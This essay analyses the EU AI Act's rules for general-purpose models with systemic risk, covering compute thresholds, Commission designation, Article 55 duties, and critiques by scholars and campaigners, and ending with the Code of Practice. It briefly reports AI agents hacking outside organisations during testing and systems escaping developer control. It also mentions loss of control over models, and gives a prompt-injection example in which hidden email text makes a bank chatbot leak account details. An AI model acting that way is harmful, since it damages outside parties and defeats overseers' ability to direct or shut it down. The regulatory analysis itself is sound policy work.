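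The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the systemic-risk label. If a laboratory trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, the refusals can help the laboratory meet its duty to reduce risk, but the model keeps the label. This seems right, because users sometimes find ways around refusals, and removing the label would also remove the duty to check that the safeguard works.

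Filing an objection does not suspend the laboratory's duties. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must let the laboratory see a draft decision and respond. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when the laboratory learns of the decision. The laboratory must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a 2025 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche point out that the Act makes it easier to classify a model as a systemic risk than to remove that classification. They infer that the legislators worried more about missing a risky model than about burdening a harmless one.

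### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria. Some concern how the provider built the model, such as the number of parameters, the data and the compute. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can access, and the types of input and output it handles. The rest concern its reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

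The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, which it says consists of 60 independent experts. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, all of which are hard to assess from a compute figure.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model qualified, whereas for a model designated under Annex XIII they apply only once the provider learns of the decision.

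Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Neither the Commission's *General FAQ* nor its page on the scientific panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions such a list or the designation of any model. This is only weak evidence that no list or designation exists, since the Commission might announce a decision elsewhere. With a public list, the software firm would not have to ask the laboratory whether the extra duties apply to the model in its CV tool.

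### What the label changes

Article 53 sets duties for general-purpose models of any size. A laboratory that provides such a model must keep technical documentation on its design, training, testing, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give separate documents, without waiting for a request, to software firms that build the model into their products. These documents should explain what the model does well and badly. The European Commission says they include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and the origin of its data.

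The laboratory also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets publishers reserve their rights over text that companies could otherwise mine for data. The laboratory must identify and respect these reservations. It must also publish a summary of its training content using a template from the AI Office. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

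Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. To qualify, a provider must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model free of charge, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. Meyers and colleagues note that many models are only partly open, for instance because the provider does not allow changes. The exemption is reasonable, since anyone can examine an open model directly. But the parameters do not reveal what the model was trained on, and the provider must still publish a summary of the training content.

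Open models with systemic risk are not exempt. If the laboratory published its 400-billion-parameter model, it would have all the ordinary duties and those in Article 55. Regulators have reason to be more cautious about open models with systemic risk, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Article 55 adds four duties. The laboratory must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
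- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack and theft.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and the Code of Practice supplies much of it.

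| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model that qualifies for the exemption | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
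| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The four duties in Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

These duties continue after release. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the main training run and treats later development by the provider as part of the same model. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The laboratory therefore has very different duties for its two models. It must evaluate the 400-billion-parameter model for systemic risks throughout the model's life. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it needs documentation and a copyright policy, and the rules for models would not require it to report a serious accident involving that model. This difference is reasonable only if the threshold does a good job of separating models that pose systemic risks from those that don't.

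### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. The count probably dates from around mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, puts the total at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

Training runs are also getting larger. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold. Epoch AI extended current trends and projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the projection is roughly right, about as many models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP as exceeded the threshold itself in 2025.

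This makes the presumption less accurate, because high-impact capabilities are supposed to match those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but is unlikely to be today. Its provider still has to notify the Commission and either accept the duties or prove that the model has fallen behind. This burden is small for a large company but would probably be greater for a European start-up crossing the threshold for the first time.

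### The protein model ESM3

Other models may be dangerous without coming near 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. Users can reach the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through the developer's online service, which filters requests for safety.

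The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. The paper therefore argues that providers of such models should have to assess and reduce these risks. Under current rules, they probably do not have to.

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk. ESM3 produces proteins rather than human language, so it does not meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside that category. Lowering the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would therefore not bring ESM3 under the systemic-risk rules.

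Qureshi and colleagues find some support for a broader reading. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks within biology, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, but the legislators may have been thinking of general models that can also handle such sequences, which weakens this evidence.

The paper's training compute figure for the smallest version also looks wrong. It is listed as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹. The higher figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download falls short of 10²³ FLOP and also fails the language condition.

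The evidence of danger is limited. The researchers rated the seven steps by their own judgement and acknowledge that they did not test the ratings by experiment. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. But the legal gap exists whether or not ESM3 is dangerous. A more capable protein model could also fall into it, and its provider would have no duty under Article 55 to find out how dangerous it was.

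The paper proposes four remedies:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing law.
- It could revise its guidelines to cover models that are general within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model that is not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

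The researchers prefer to combine the first two options, which would be quickest. Designation alone would contradict the Commission's own guidelines. An amendment would take longer, but the Commission would not have to stretch "general-purpose" to cover a specialised tool.

### More capability from less training

A different problem arises when a small model gains the abilities of a large one. In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student", often by writing examples for it to learn from. Meyers and colleagues argue that the student may inherit the teacher's risks while staying below the threshold. They attribute much of the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek to distillation. They also list better data, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results.

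Suppose the laboratory's 400-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train its 70-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP to the smaller model's total. The total rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model does not count toward it.

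Heavier distillation can put a student model over the threshold. If the teacher generated five trillion tokens that the laboratory kept private, the student's total would be about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just enough for the presumption of systemic risk. If the laboratory published the same data, the compute used to generate them would no longer count, and the student would fall below the threshold again. The Commission excludes such data because it may be impossible to distinguish them from other public data. The exclusion is practical, but it makes the student's legal status depend on whether the data were published, which has no effect on what the student can do.

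Meyers and colleagues also read the guidelines as treating a model that the original provider distils as part of the original model. On that reading, the distilled model would come under the extra duties regardless of its own training compute, but a model that another company distilled from the same original would not, even if it were equally capable.

### Compute spent in use

The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. Many recent models produce a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and they often solve harder problems when they reason for longer. Each token takes the 70-billion-parameter model about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. A company could let the model reason a hundred times longer on a difficult problem, and the model's training compute would still be 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

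The laboratory must count the compute used to train a model to reason, but not the compute the model uses when it reasons. The same training figure can therefore correspond to quite different abilities, depending on how much a customer spends on each answer. This weakens the link between training compute and capability but does not break it, because longer reasoning does little for a model that lacks the necessary knowledge.

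### The threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds treat compute as an indirect measure of danger. According to Meyers and colleagues, Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that more compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler also argued that a threshold can pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that companies can estimate compute objectively and early.

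The strongest argument for using training compute is that a laboratory knows its compute budget before training begins, when there is no model to test for capabilities. Supporters' other argument, that outsiders can verify the figure, is less convincing. When a company does not disclose the details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark performance, so the outside check relies on the same capability that compute is supposed to predict.

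Meyers and colleagues, whose project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, recommend that the AI Office reconsider the thresholds. They warn that companies and regulators will spend their time calculating FLOP rather than examining risks, and that some companies will try to game the figure. They suggest the number of users as another simple measure, which would be easier to count, harder to manipulate and independent of any particular technique.

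User numbers are a reasonable guide to harms that grow with exposure, such as a flaw that spreads through thousands of products, and Annex XIII already takes them into account. They are much less useful for assessing a model that could help one person make a weapon. They are also known only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

The Commission's power to designate models by capability is the better safeguard against models that the compute threshold misses. It could cover a distilled model or a small model that reasons for a long time, though it could cover ESM3 only if ESM3 counted as general-purpose. To use this power, the Commission has to learn of the model, gather evidence and be ready to defend its decision. Under the compute threshold, the provider, which knows most about the model, has to take the first step. If the Commission seldom designates models, the threshold,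 which is too crude for this purpose, will in effect determine which providers have the extra duties.

The Commission can also change the threshold, and must do so where necessary, through a delegated act, which is secondary law that adjusts details of the Act. Osborne Clarke's text from the end of July 2026 still gives 10²⁵. It is unclear whether the figure should rise or fall. Training runs have grown, so the presumption now covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. However, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and that favours a lower threshold.

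Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt the laboratory's 400-billion-parameter model from the presumption, while lowering it to 5 × 10²⁴ would bring in the 70-billion-parameter model, along with many models that nobody considers dangerous. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could instead keep compute as the trigger for notification and rely more on capability tests once a model exists.

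## Four views on whether the two halves fit together

The Commission treats the AI Act's rules for systems and its rules for models as layers of one scheme. Some critics of this view think the model rules were a mistake, others think they start too late, and others think product law was the wrong starting point for much of what the Act covers.

### How far the model rules depart from product law

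The two sides mostly agree on what the law says. Kaminski and Selbst describe how the legislators kept their draft after ChatGPT appeared and added rules for models. These rules use similar ideas but rely on different institutions. A laboratory has to write documentation much like a software firm's, but its models do not go through conformity assessment, which Kaminski and Selbst call "the central framework for the law overall". No notified body examines the model, and the laboratory signs no declaration of conformity. Because the legislators saw these models as inherently transnational, they gave supervision to the Commission instead of to national authorities.

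Some products don't fit neatly into either set of rules. A chatbot that can do almost anything its model can do is a "general-purpose AI system" under the Act. Kaminski and Selbst point out that such systems belong to none of the Act's risk tiers, although a company may build one into a product that does belong to a tier.

They also find it odd that the Act presumes conformity for general-purpose AI models that follow harmonised standards, since it never requires a conformity assessment for these models. The presumption is less strange than it looks, because AI labs still have duties on documentation, testing and security, and could use a standard to judge when they have done enough.

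Kaminski and Selbst call the AI Act "a complicated Frankenstein" and expect it to have trouble winning acceptance. EU data protection law built on decades of national law and an earlier directive, whereas the AI Act went from proposal to regulation in three years. But a law written quickly can still work, and the Commission argues that this one does.

### Layers of one scheme

On 6 May 2026 a committee of the European Parliament discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed many members. Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told them that EU cybersecurity law was "designed to be future-proof". According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, she said that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, would together protect AI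 with systemic risks and ordinary products that contain AI. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has also praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents.

These statements rest on the argument that each company should be responsible for what it controls. The laboratory chose the training data and can test whether its model helps people make pathogens. The software firm cannot retrain the model, and because it sells a recruitment tool, it may not think to ask about pathogens. But it decides how the tool ranks applicants, which the laboratory may know nothing about. A flaw in the model could also appear in a thousand products at once, and none of their makers could fix it alone.

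The Act's wording supports this reading. The two sets of rules share the concepts of provider and placing on the market, and the laboratory's documentation is supposed to help the firm with its own. The recitals state that the model rules "should apply also when these models are integrated" into a system, so the laboratory keeps its duties after the firm has built its product.

Meyers and colleagues criticise much of the Act, but they explain well why legislators wanted two layers. During the negotiations, companies that made AI systems argued that they could not be responsible for risks from somebody else's model, while companies that made models replied that they could not be responsible for risks that arose only once somebody had built a product. A law that put the whole burden on one group would have encouraged that group to blame the other.

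Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, thinks the scheme has a gap. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) points out that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but gives the makers of products no matching duties. Suppose a company builds a writing assistant on the laboratory's 400-billion-parameter model. The assistant has no listed high-risk use, so its maker mainly has to tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark the output. Yet people use the model's abilities through products like this one. Carey fears that companies will avoid closer scrutiny by putting powerful models into products that count as minimal-risk.

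Carey goes too far in claiming that any system containing a model with systemic risk is "necessarily imbued" with that risk. If a firm used the model only to sort invoices into folders, and nobody could type in a question, the system would reveal little of the model's information about pathogens. The Commission can also reply that the laboratory that developed the model must assess risks from its use, whoever built the product.

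That reply works only if the laboratory finds out what happens in other companies' products, and Meyers and colleagues show that it may not. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the Act's incident rules do not require it to warn the companies that build on the model, or require those companies to tell it about their own incidents. If a bank discovered that hidden text in an email could make its chatbot reveal account details, the bank could choose not to tell the laboratory. If the laboratory found out anyway, it could choose not to tell the software firm, whose CV tool might have the same weakness.

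Contracts may fill part of this gap, since makers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with their suppliers about information and assistance. But a layered scheme needs warnings to pass from one layer to another, and the Act mostly leaves them to private arrangements.

### Regulating uses instead of models

France, Germany and Italy argued in 2023 that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Meyers and colleagues base a milder version of this argument on *technological neutrality*, a long-standing principle of EU lawmaking. They distinguish three meanings of the term: the law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job, it should not need constant amendment as technology changes, and it should not steer innovation towards particular solutions.

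The Act's definition of an AI system does well on all three counts. It covers programs that apply logical rules as well as those that learned from millions of examples, because it describes what a system does rather than how it works. Meyers and colleagues see the compute thresholds for models as a break with this approach, and the weak link between training compute and danger supports their view.

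They also want the law to be neutral about how companies divide the work of making AI. The Act assumes a fairly simple chain in which one company makes a model, another turns it into a system and a third uses the system. In practice, a product may use several models, which a company may get from a hosting platform. Microsoft's catalogue alone offered more than 1,700 models when the paper appeared in November 2025. It is unclear whether such a platform is a provider, a distributor, a supplier or none of these, although it would be well placed to warn thousands of customers about a flaw.

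European telecoms law had a similar problem. A 2002 definition fitted traditional telephone services. Meyers and colleagues recount that internet calling services escaped some of the same duties, even when they did much the same job, and that companies complained for years until the EU changed the definition.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection to rules for models. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their best-known example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the link is malicious, and the model has no information about where it leads. A model that refused to write anything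 a criminal could use this way would have to refuse to write work emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for example in software that checks links.

If regulators applied this reasoning to the Act, they would examine whether the CV tool discriminates and whether email services catch phishing. Since no model is safe in general under this reasoning, they would not ask the laboratory to show that its model is.

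None of these writers goes quite as far as the three governments did. Meyers and colleagues say that the legislators could conceivably have left all responsibility with system providers, but they do not ask the EU to abolish the model rules. They accept that a law may single out a technology for an objective reason, such as a good indicator of risk. They want the EU to reconsider the compute thresholds and adopt a general principle that every company in the chain must make sure the others have the information they need. They also propose a shared database of AI incidents, like those used in aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor see value in testing models for early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

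The phishing example is persuasive but does not cover every danger. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, and a model can often recognise a request for them. The model rules also make sense even if no model can be safe everywhere. If a laboratory's tests show that its model can break into hospital networks, hospitals need to know. Protecting the model from theft makes sense too, because a thief would ignore every safeguard in the products built on it.

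AI agents make it harder to base rules on a product's intended use. Suppose the insurance company gives its staff an agent that can use any of the company's software to arrange meetings, shortlist job applicants and price life insurance policies. Only the second and third tasks are on the Act's high-risk list. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for such an agent could change from task to task, or that its maker might have to build the whole product to the high-risk standard. They would rely more on monitoring after release and on the deployer, which sets the agent's goals and permissions. This is sensible, but it also implies that "intended purpose" is a weaker guide to a product's risks the more general the product becomes.

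### Danger before the sale

Product law does not need to apply to a toy until the manufacturer is ready to sell it, because a toy still in the factory cannot choke a child. But an AI model with internet access can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

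The third view starts from this difference. Its supporters want rules on systemic risk but think the legislators tied them to the wrong event, the placing of a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exempts a laboratory's newest model before release, when the laboratory understands it least.

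The campaigners closest to this view wrote to the EU's heads of government in November 2026. They included The Future Society, the AI safety organisation CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically during the year. They said that new models had become dangerously good at cyberattacks, and that AI systems outside their developers' control had attacked European computer systems.

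The signatories made two main requests about the AI Act. They wanted the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, from requests for information to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies themselves declare.

Neither request would change when the duties begin. The signatories' account of the danger supports an earlier start more than their demands do. If a model can get out of control during testing, a duty that begins at release comes too late. The threat of removal from the market also means little for a model that is not yet on the market.

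Members of the European Parliament had raised related worries in the May debate. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian liberal, warned of large-scale attacks on hospitals and banks and asked for "clear rules". Leila Chaibi, of the French left, doubted that EU law could deal with open-source models that might appear within six to twelve months. Two days earlier, thirty MEPs had written to the Commission saying the EU was "ill-equipped" for tools such as Mythos. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that the Commission had held several meetings with Anthropic without getting access to Mythos.

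This episode supports an earlier trigger less strongly than it first appears to. In May the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers against any model provider, whether or not its model was on the market. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the MEPs that from 2 August it would be able to demand access for evaluation. The thirty MEPs asked for changes to cybersecurity rules, which is a different remedy from changing when the AI Act applies.

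There are also good reasons to tie duties to the market, one of which is constitutional. As Kaminski and Selbst explain, the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and it justifies the AI Act largely as regulation of its internal market. A duty that begins when a company sells a model in Europe is clearly linked to that market. The link is much weaker for a duty covering an experiment in California on a model that no European can buy. It may still be strong enough, because the EU has come to interpret its internal-market powers very broadly, as Kaminski and Selbst note, and an escaped model could harm European companies wherever it was trained.

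Another reason is that applying a law from the first training step could burden research, including university projects and failed experiments that will never reach the public. This objection is weaker against rules limited to the largest training runs, which few universities can afford.

The Commission can add that the Act already covers the period before a sale. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before finishing its training, and Article 55 covers risks that come from development. This argument is harder to apply to a model that its developer uses only internally and never releases, because there may be no sale to tie these obligations to.

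### Harms that are hard to measure

In *The EU AI Act* (2025), the law professors Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit also call the Act a hybrid, but of product safety and fundamental rights protection. The CV tool alone involves both. Its maker has to secure it against manipulation, which is ordinary product safety, and look for discrimination, which is a matter of rights. Almada and Petit's criticism would therefore apply even if the Act had no rules for general-purpose models.

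Almada and Petit warn that the combination can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two traditions. Their argument has three themes: technology changes faster than law, lawmakers see technology through a particular "regulatory lens", and institutions tend to keep to their established habits. In an earlier version about the draft Act, Almada and Petit (2022) described the problem as "a mismatch between means and ends".

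Kaminski and Selbst describe the mismatch in more detail. Under EU fundamental rights law, the test is usually whether someone violated a right, not whether the harm exceeded a certain level. Product law allows for some harm and relies partly on recalls to limit it. Recalls can limit the harm from a faulty lift motor, but the software firm could not use one to undo two years of rejection letters.

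The authorities are also used to different work. Member states can assign market surveillance to bodies that already enforce product law, and Kaminski and Selbst give the example of Finland's transport and communications agency. Such an agency may know a great deal about equipment but little about discrimination in hiring. Luxembourg and Malta instead chose their data protection authorities, so regulators with quite different expertise could oversee the same tool in different countries.

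People who suffer harm have few ways to challenge it under the Act. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives the applicant no right to sue the authority or the software firm. Under the EU's data protection law, people can sue both regulators and companies, and their cases have allowed the Court of Justice to develop and defend data protection rights. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Court will get as many chances to do this under the AI Act.

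Carey makes a related argument about the rules for models. In finance, "systemic risk" means the risk that one bank's failure will spread to others through their connections, as happened in 2008. The AI Act uses the term much more broadly, to include effects on health, democracy and society as a whole. A study Carey cites finds thirteen sources of such risk and fifty contributing factors. Carey concludes that the term mostly stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do. Carey also compares the compute threshold to an "empty formula", an idea borrowed from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because it does not specify which dangers the law is meant to prevent.

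Carey argues that the Act leaves much of the decision about what counts as a systemic risk to the companies that create the risk, and that they will tend to choose dangers they can measure. The third draft of the Code of Practice listed risks to fundamental rights among those for "potential consideration", while it always required companies to assess certain other risks.

Some of the Act's negotiators were worried too. Brando Benifei led the negotiations for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas led them for the Council. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) joined other negotiators in urging the Commission to reject any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

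Carey nevertheless agrees that general-purpose AI needs regulation, which limits the force of the criticism. The uncertainty existed before the law did. Legislators in 2024 could have written a precise list of dangers, but it would probably have been wrong within a few years. In Carey's own example, EU fishing rules set the mesh of nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Experts later came to think that catching the largest fish also did damage, since it removed those most likely to have large offspring. The rule failed even though it was precise. A vaguer duty to fish sustainably would have been harder to enforce but easier to adapt.

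Data protection and equality law also apply to the CV tool, so people don't rely on product law alone. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product-safety approach. The technical file and the logs could even help to enforce those laws, because they record how the tool works and what it did. Without them, an equality body investigating an employer would have much less evidence.

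The standards bodies are also less private than they may seem. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has a right to see the standards at issue in the case. AI cases may also reach the Court by unexpected routes. For example, a court in Sofia has referred questions about the AI Act to it in a dispute over automatically generated phone bills.

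During the negotiations, the legislators added protections that do not come from product law. These include a right to an explanation of certain decisions and the *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which requires some deployers to identify who a high-risk system could harm before they start using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The insurance company will therefore have to assess its pricing software from 2 December 2027, but probably not its CV tool. This exception is hard to defend, because applicants could suffer discrimination just as customers could. It suggests that the legislators added to the product model without rethinking it.

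### What evidence would settle the dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much harm a society should accept in return for useful technology. But much of it depends on how the Act works in practice, where the views lead to different predictions.

One dispute is whether a code can substitute for standards. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with more than a thousand participants, and the Commission approved it. Kaminski and Selbst cite reports that the model companies had a "special seat at the table", with early access to the text. They suspect a company could keep following the Code even if a stricter standard appeared later. The Act is not entirely clear on this, because it lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published" but also mentions codes and standards as alternatives.

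Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the final text as "a necessary first layer of protection" but worried about how it would be implemented. The Commission's view would gain support if the AI Office could use the Code to tell good work from bad, and if the Code led companies to test or protect their models better. Carey's criticism is largely right if companies can set their own limits for acceptable risk and nobody can effectively challenge them. The case for regulating uses would be stronger if models passed every test in the Code and the products built on them still caused serious harm.

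The date on which duties begin will matter most when something goes wrong inside a laboratory. If the Commission investigates an incident with an unreleased model, gets the information it needs and can require changes, the existing trigger would look adequate. But if the company can refuse because it never placed the model on the market, the case for an earlier trigger becomes very strong. The cause of the incident also matters. If an investigation found that the model did damage mainly because someone had mistakenly connected the test computer to the internet, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the danger came from the setting as much as from the model.

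Responsibility can pass down the chain only if information does too. In February 2025 Benifei told fellow MEPs of "serious concerns" about whether downstream suppliers could get information on training data, as reported in Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. If the software firm can complete its own technical file with what the laboratory provides, the two layers connect as the Commission intends. If the laboratory's documents contain too little information, the general duty to share information that Meyers and colleagues propose would be a better solution than more detailed roles. The firm might also receive everything it asked for and still not know how much difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable. In that case the problem would be the one Almada and Petit identify, the attempt to treat a right as a product requirement. Most firms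 will not have to complete these files until December 2027, so good evidence will not be available for some time.

Enforcement may be the hardest test, because one faulty product can involve both the AI Office and several national authorities. If the CV tool turned out to reject older applicants unfairly, a national authority would need to know whether the firm's ranking function or the laboratory's model was at fault. The Commission's account would be convincing if the authority could find out through the AI Office and the right company then fixed the problem. It would be much less convincing if the two companies blamed each other before different regulators while the tool stayed on sale. If authorities in two countries disagreed about whether the same ranking was discriminatory, better cooperation with the AI Office would not help, because they would be disagreeing about what fairness requires.

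## What the Code of Practice asks and what it proves

Article 55 requires the laboratory to evaluate its 400-billion-parameter model and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests to use or how much risk may remain. The Code of Practice describes how to do the testing but lets the laboratory decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Why the Act relies on a code

Standards committees fill such gaps for lifts and toys, but they are slow. The duties for models began to apply only a year after the Act entered into force, and by then the standards for high-risk systems were already late. For models, Article 56 instead provides for codes of practice, which were due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code had been ready by August 2025, the Commission could have set common rules itself.

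A committee would also have had little to standardise. Engineers have long experience of how lift cables break, but very few people had measured whether a language model helps a novice grow a pathogen, and some of them worked for the companies the rules would cover. A code suited this situation better than a standard because experts could write it in months and revise it later, though it also gave the companies a chance to shape their own rules.

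Independent experts led the four working groups described in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it inside companies. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

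The text changed between drafts. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 15 January 2025, included key performance indicators for judging how well a company kept its commitments. The drafters admitted that its parts did not yet all fit together. The third draft, released in March, had sixteen commitments on safety and security. The final version of 10 July has ten, and no performance indicators. The smaller number matters little, since one commitment can contain many measures, but without the indicators the AI Office has fewer ready-made ways to compare companies.

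Much of the Code's content came from what companies already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with documents from more than a dozen AI companies. It reports relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. This makes it hard to argue that the measures were impractical, but it doesn't show that any one company was following all of them.

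### Documentation and copyright

Two of the Code's three chapters also apply to ordinary general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* has three measures and a standard form on which the laboratory records how it built and trained its model. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), the laboratory must keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after release and answer a request from a company such as the software firm within 14 days. The laboratory can choose how much of the form to publish.

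The copyright chapter contains a single commitment, which is to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out. When the laboratory collects text from the web, it must not get around paywalls or similar barriers, and it must obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated visitors should leave alone. It must also avoid known piracy sites, try to prevent its model from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a way to complain. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that nobody monitors training data as companies collect it, so enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem afterwards. They also found in January 2026 that the planned EU list of piracy sites had not yet been published.

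### From the training run to release

The Code's third chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. If the laboratory has signed the Code and has just notified the Commission that its 400-billion-parameter model will cross the threshold, it now has to follow this chapter.

The laboratory must finish its *Safety and Security Framework* within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. It describes how the laboratory will assess and reduce systemic risks, which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous, and who in the company is responsible. The laboratory must also include an estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest danger level its models have reached so far. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within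 five business days. After release, it must review the framework at least once a year and record the reasons for every change.

The framework also sets "trigger points" for quick tests during the model's life. The laboratory might run an automated test of hacking skills each time the training compute doubles and look more closely if the score rises sharply.

**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory has to assess four specified risks:

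- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* risks, such as a model that makes it much easier for an amateur to produce a weapon;
- *loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- *cyber offence*, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids;
- *harmful manipulation*, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

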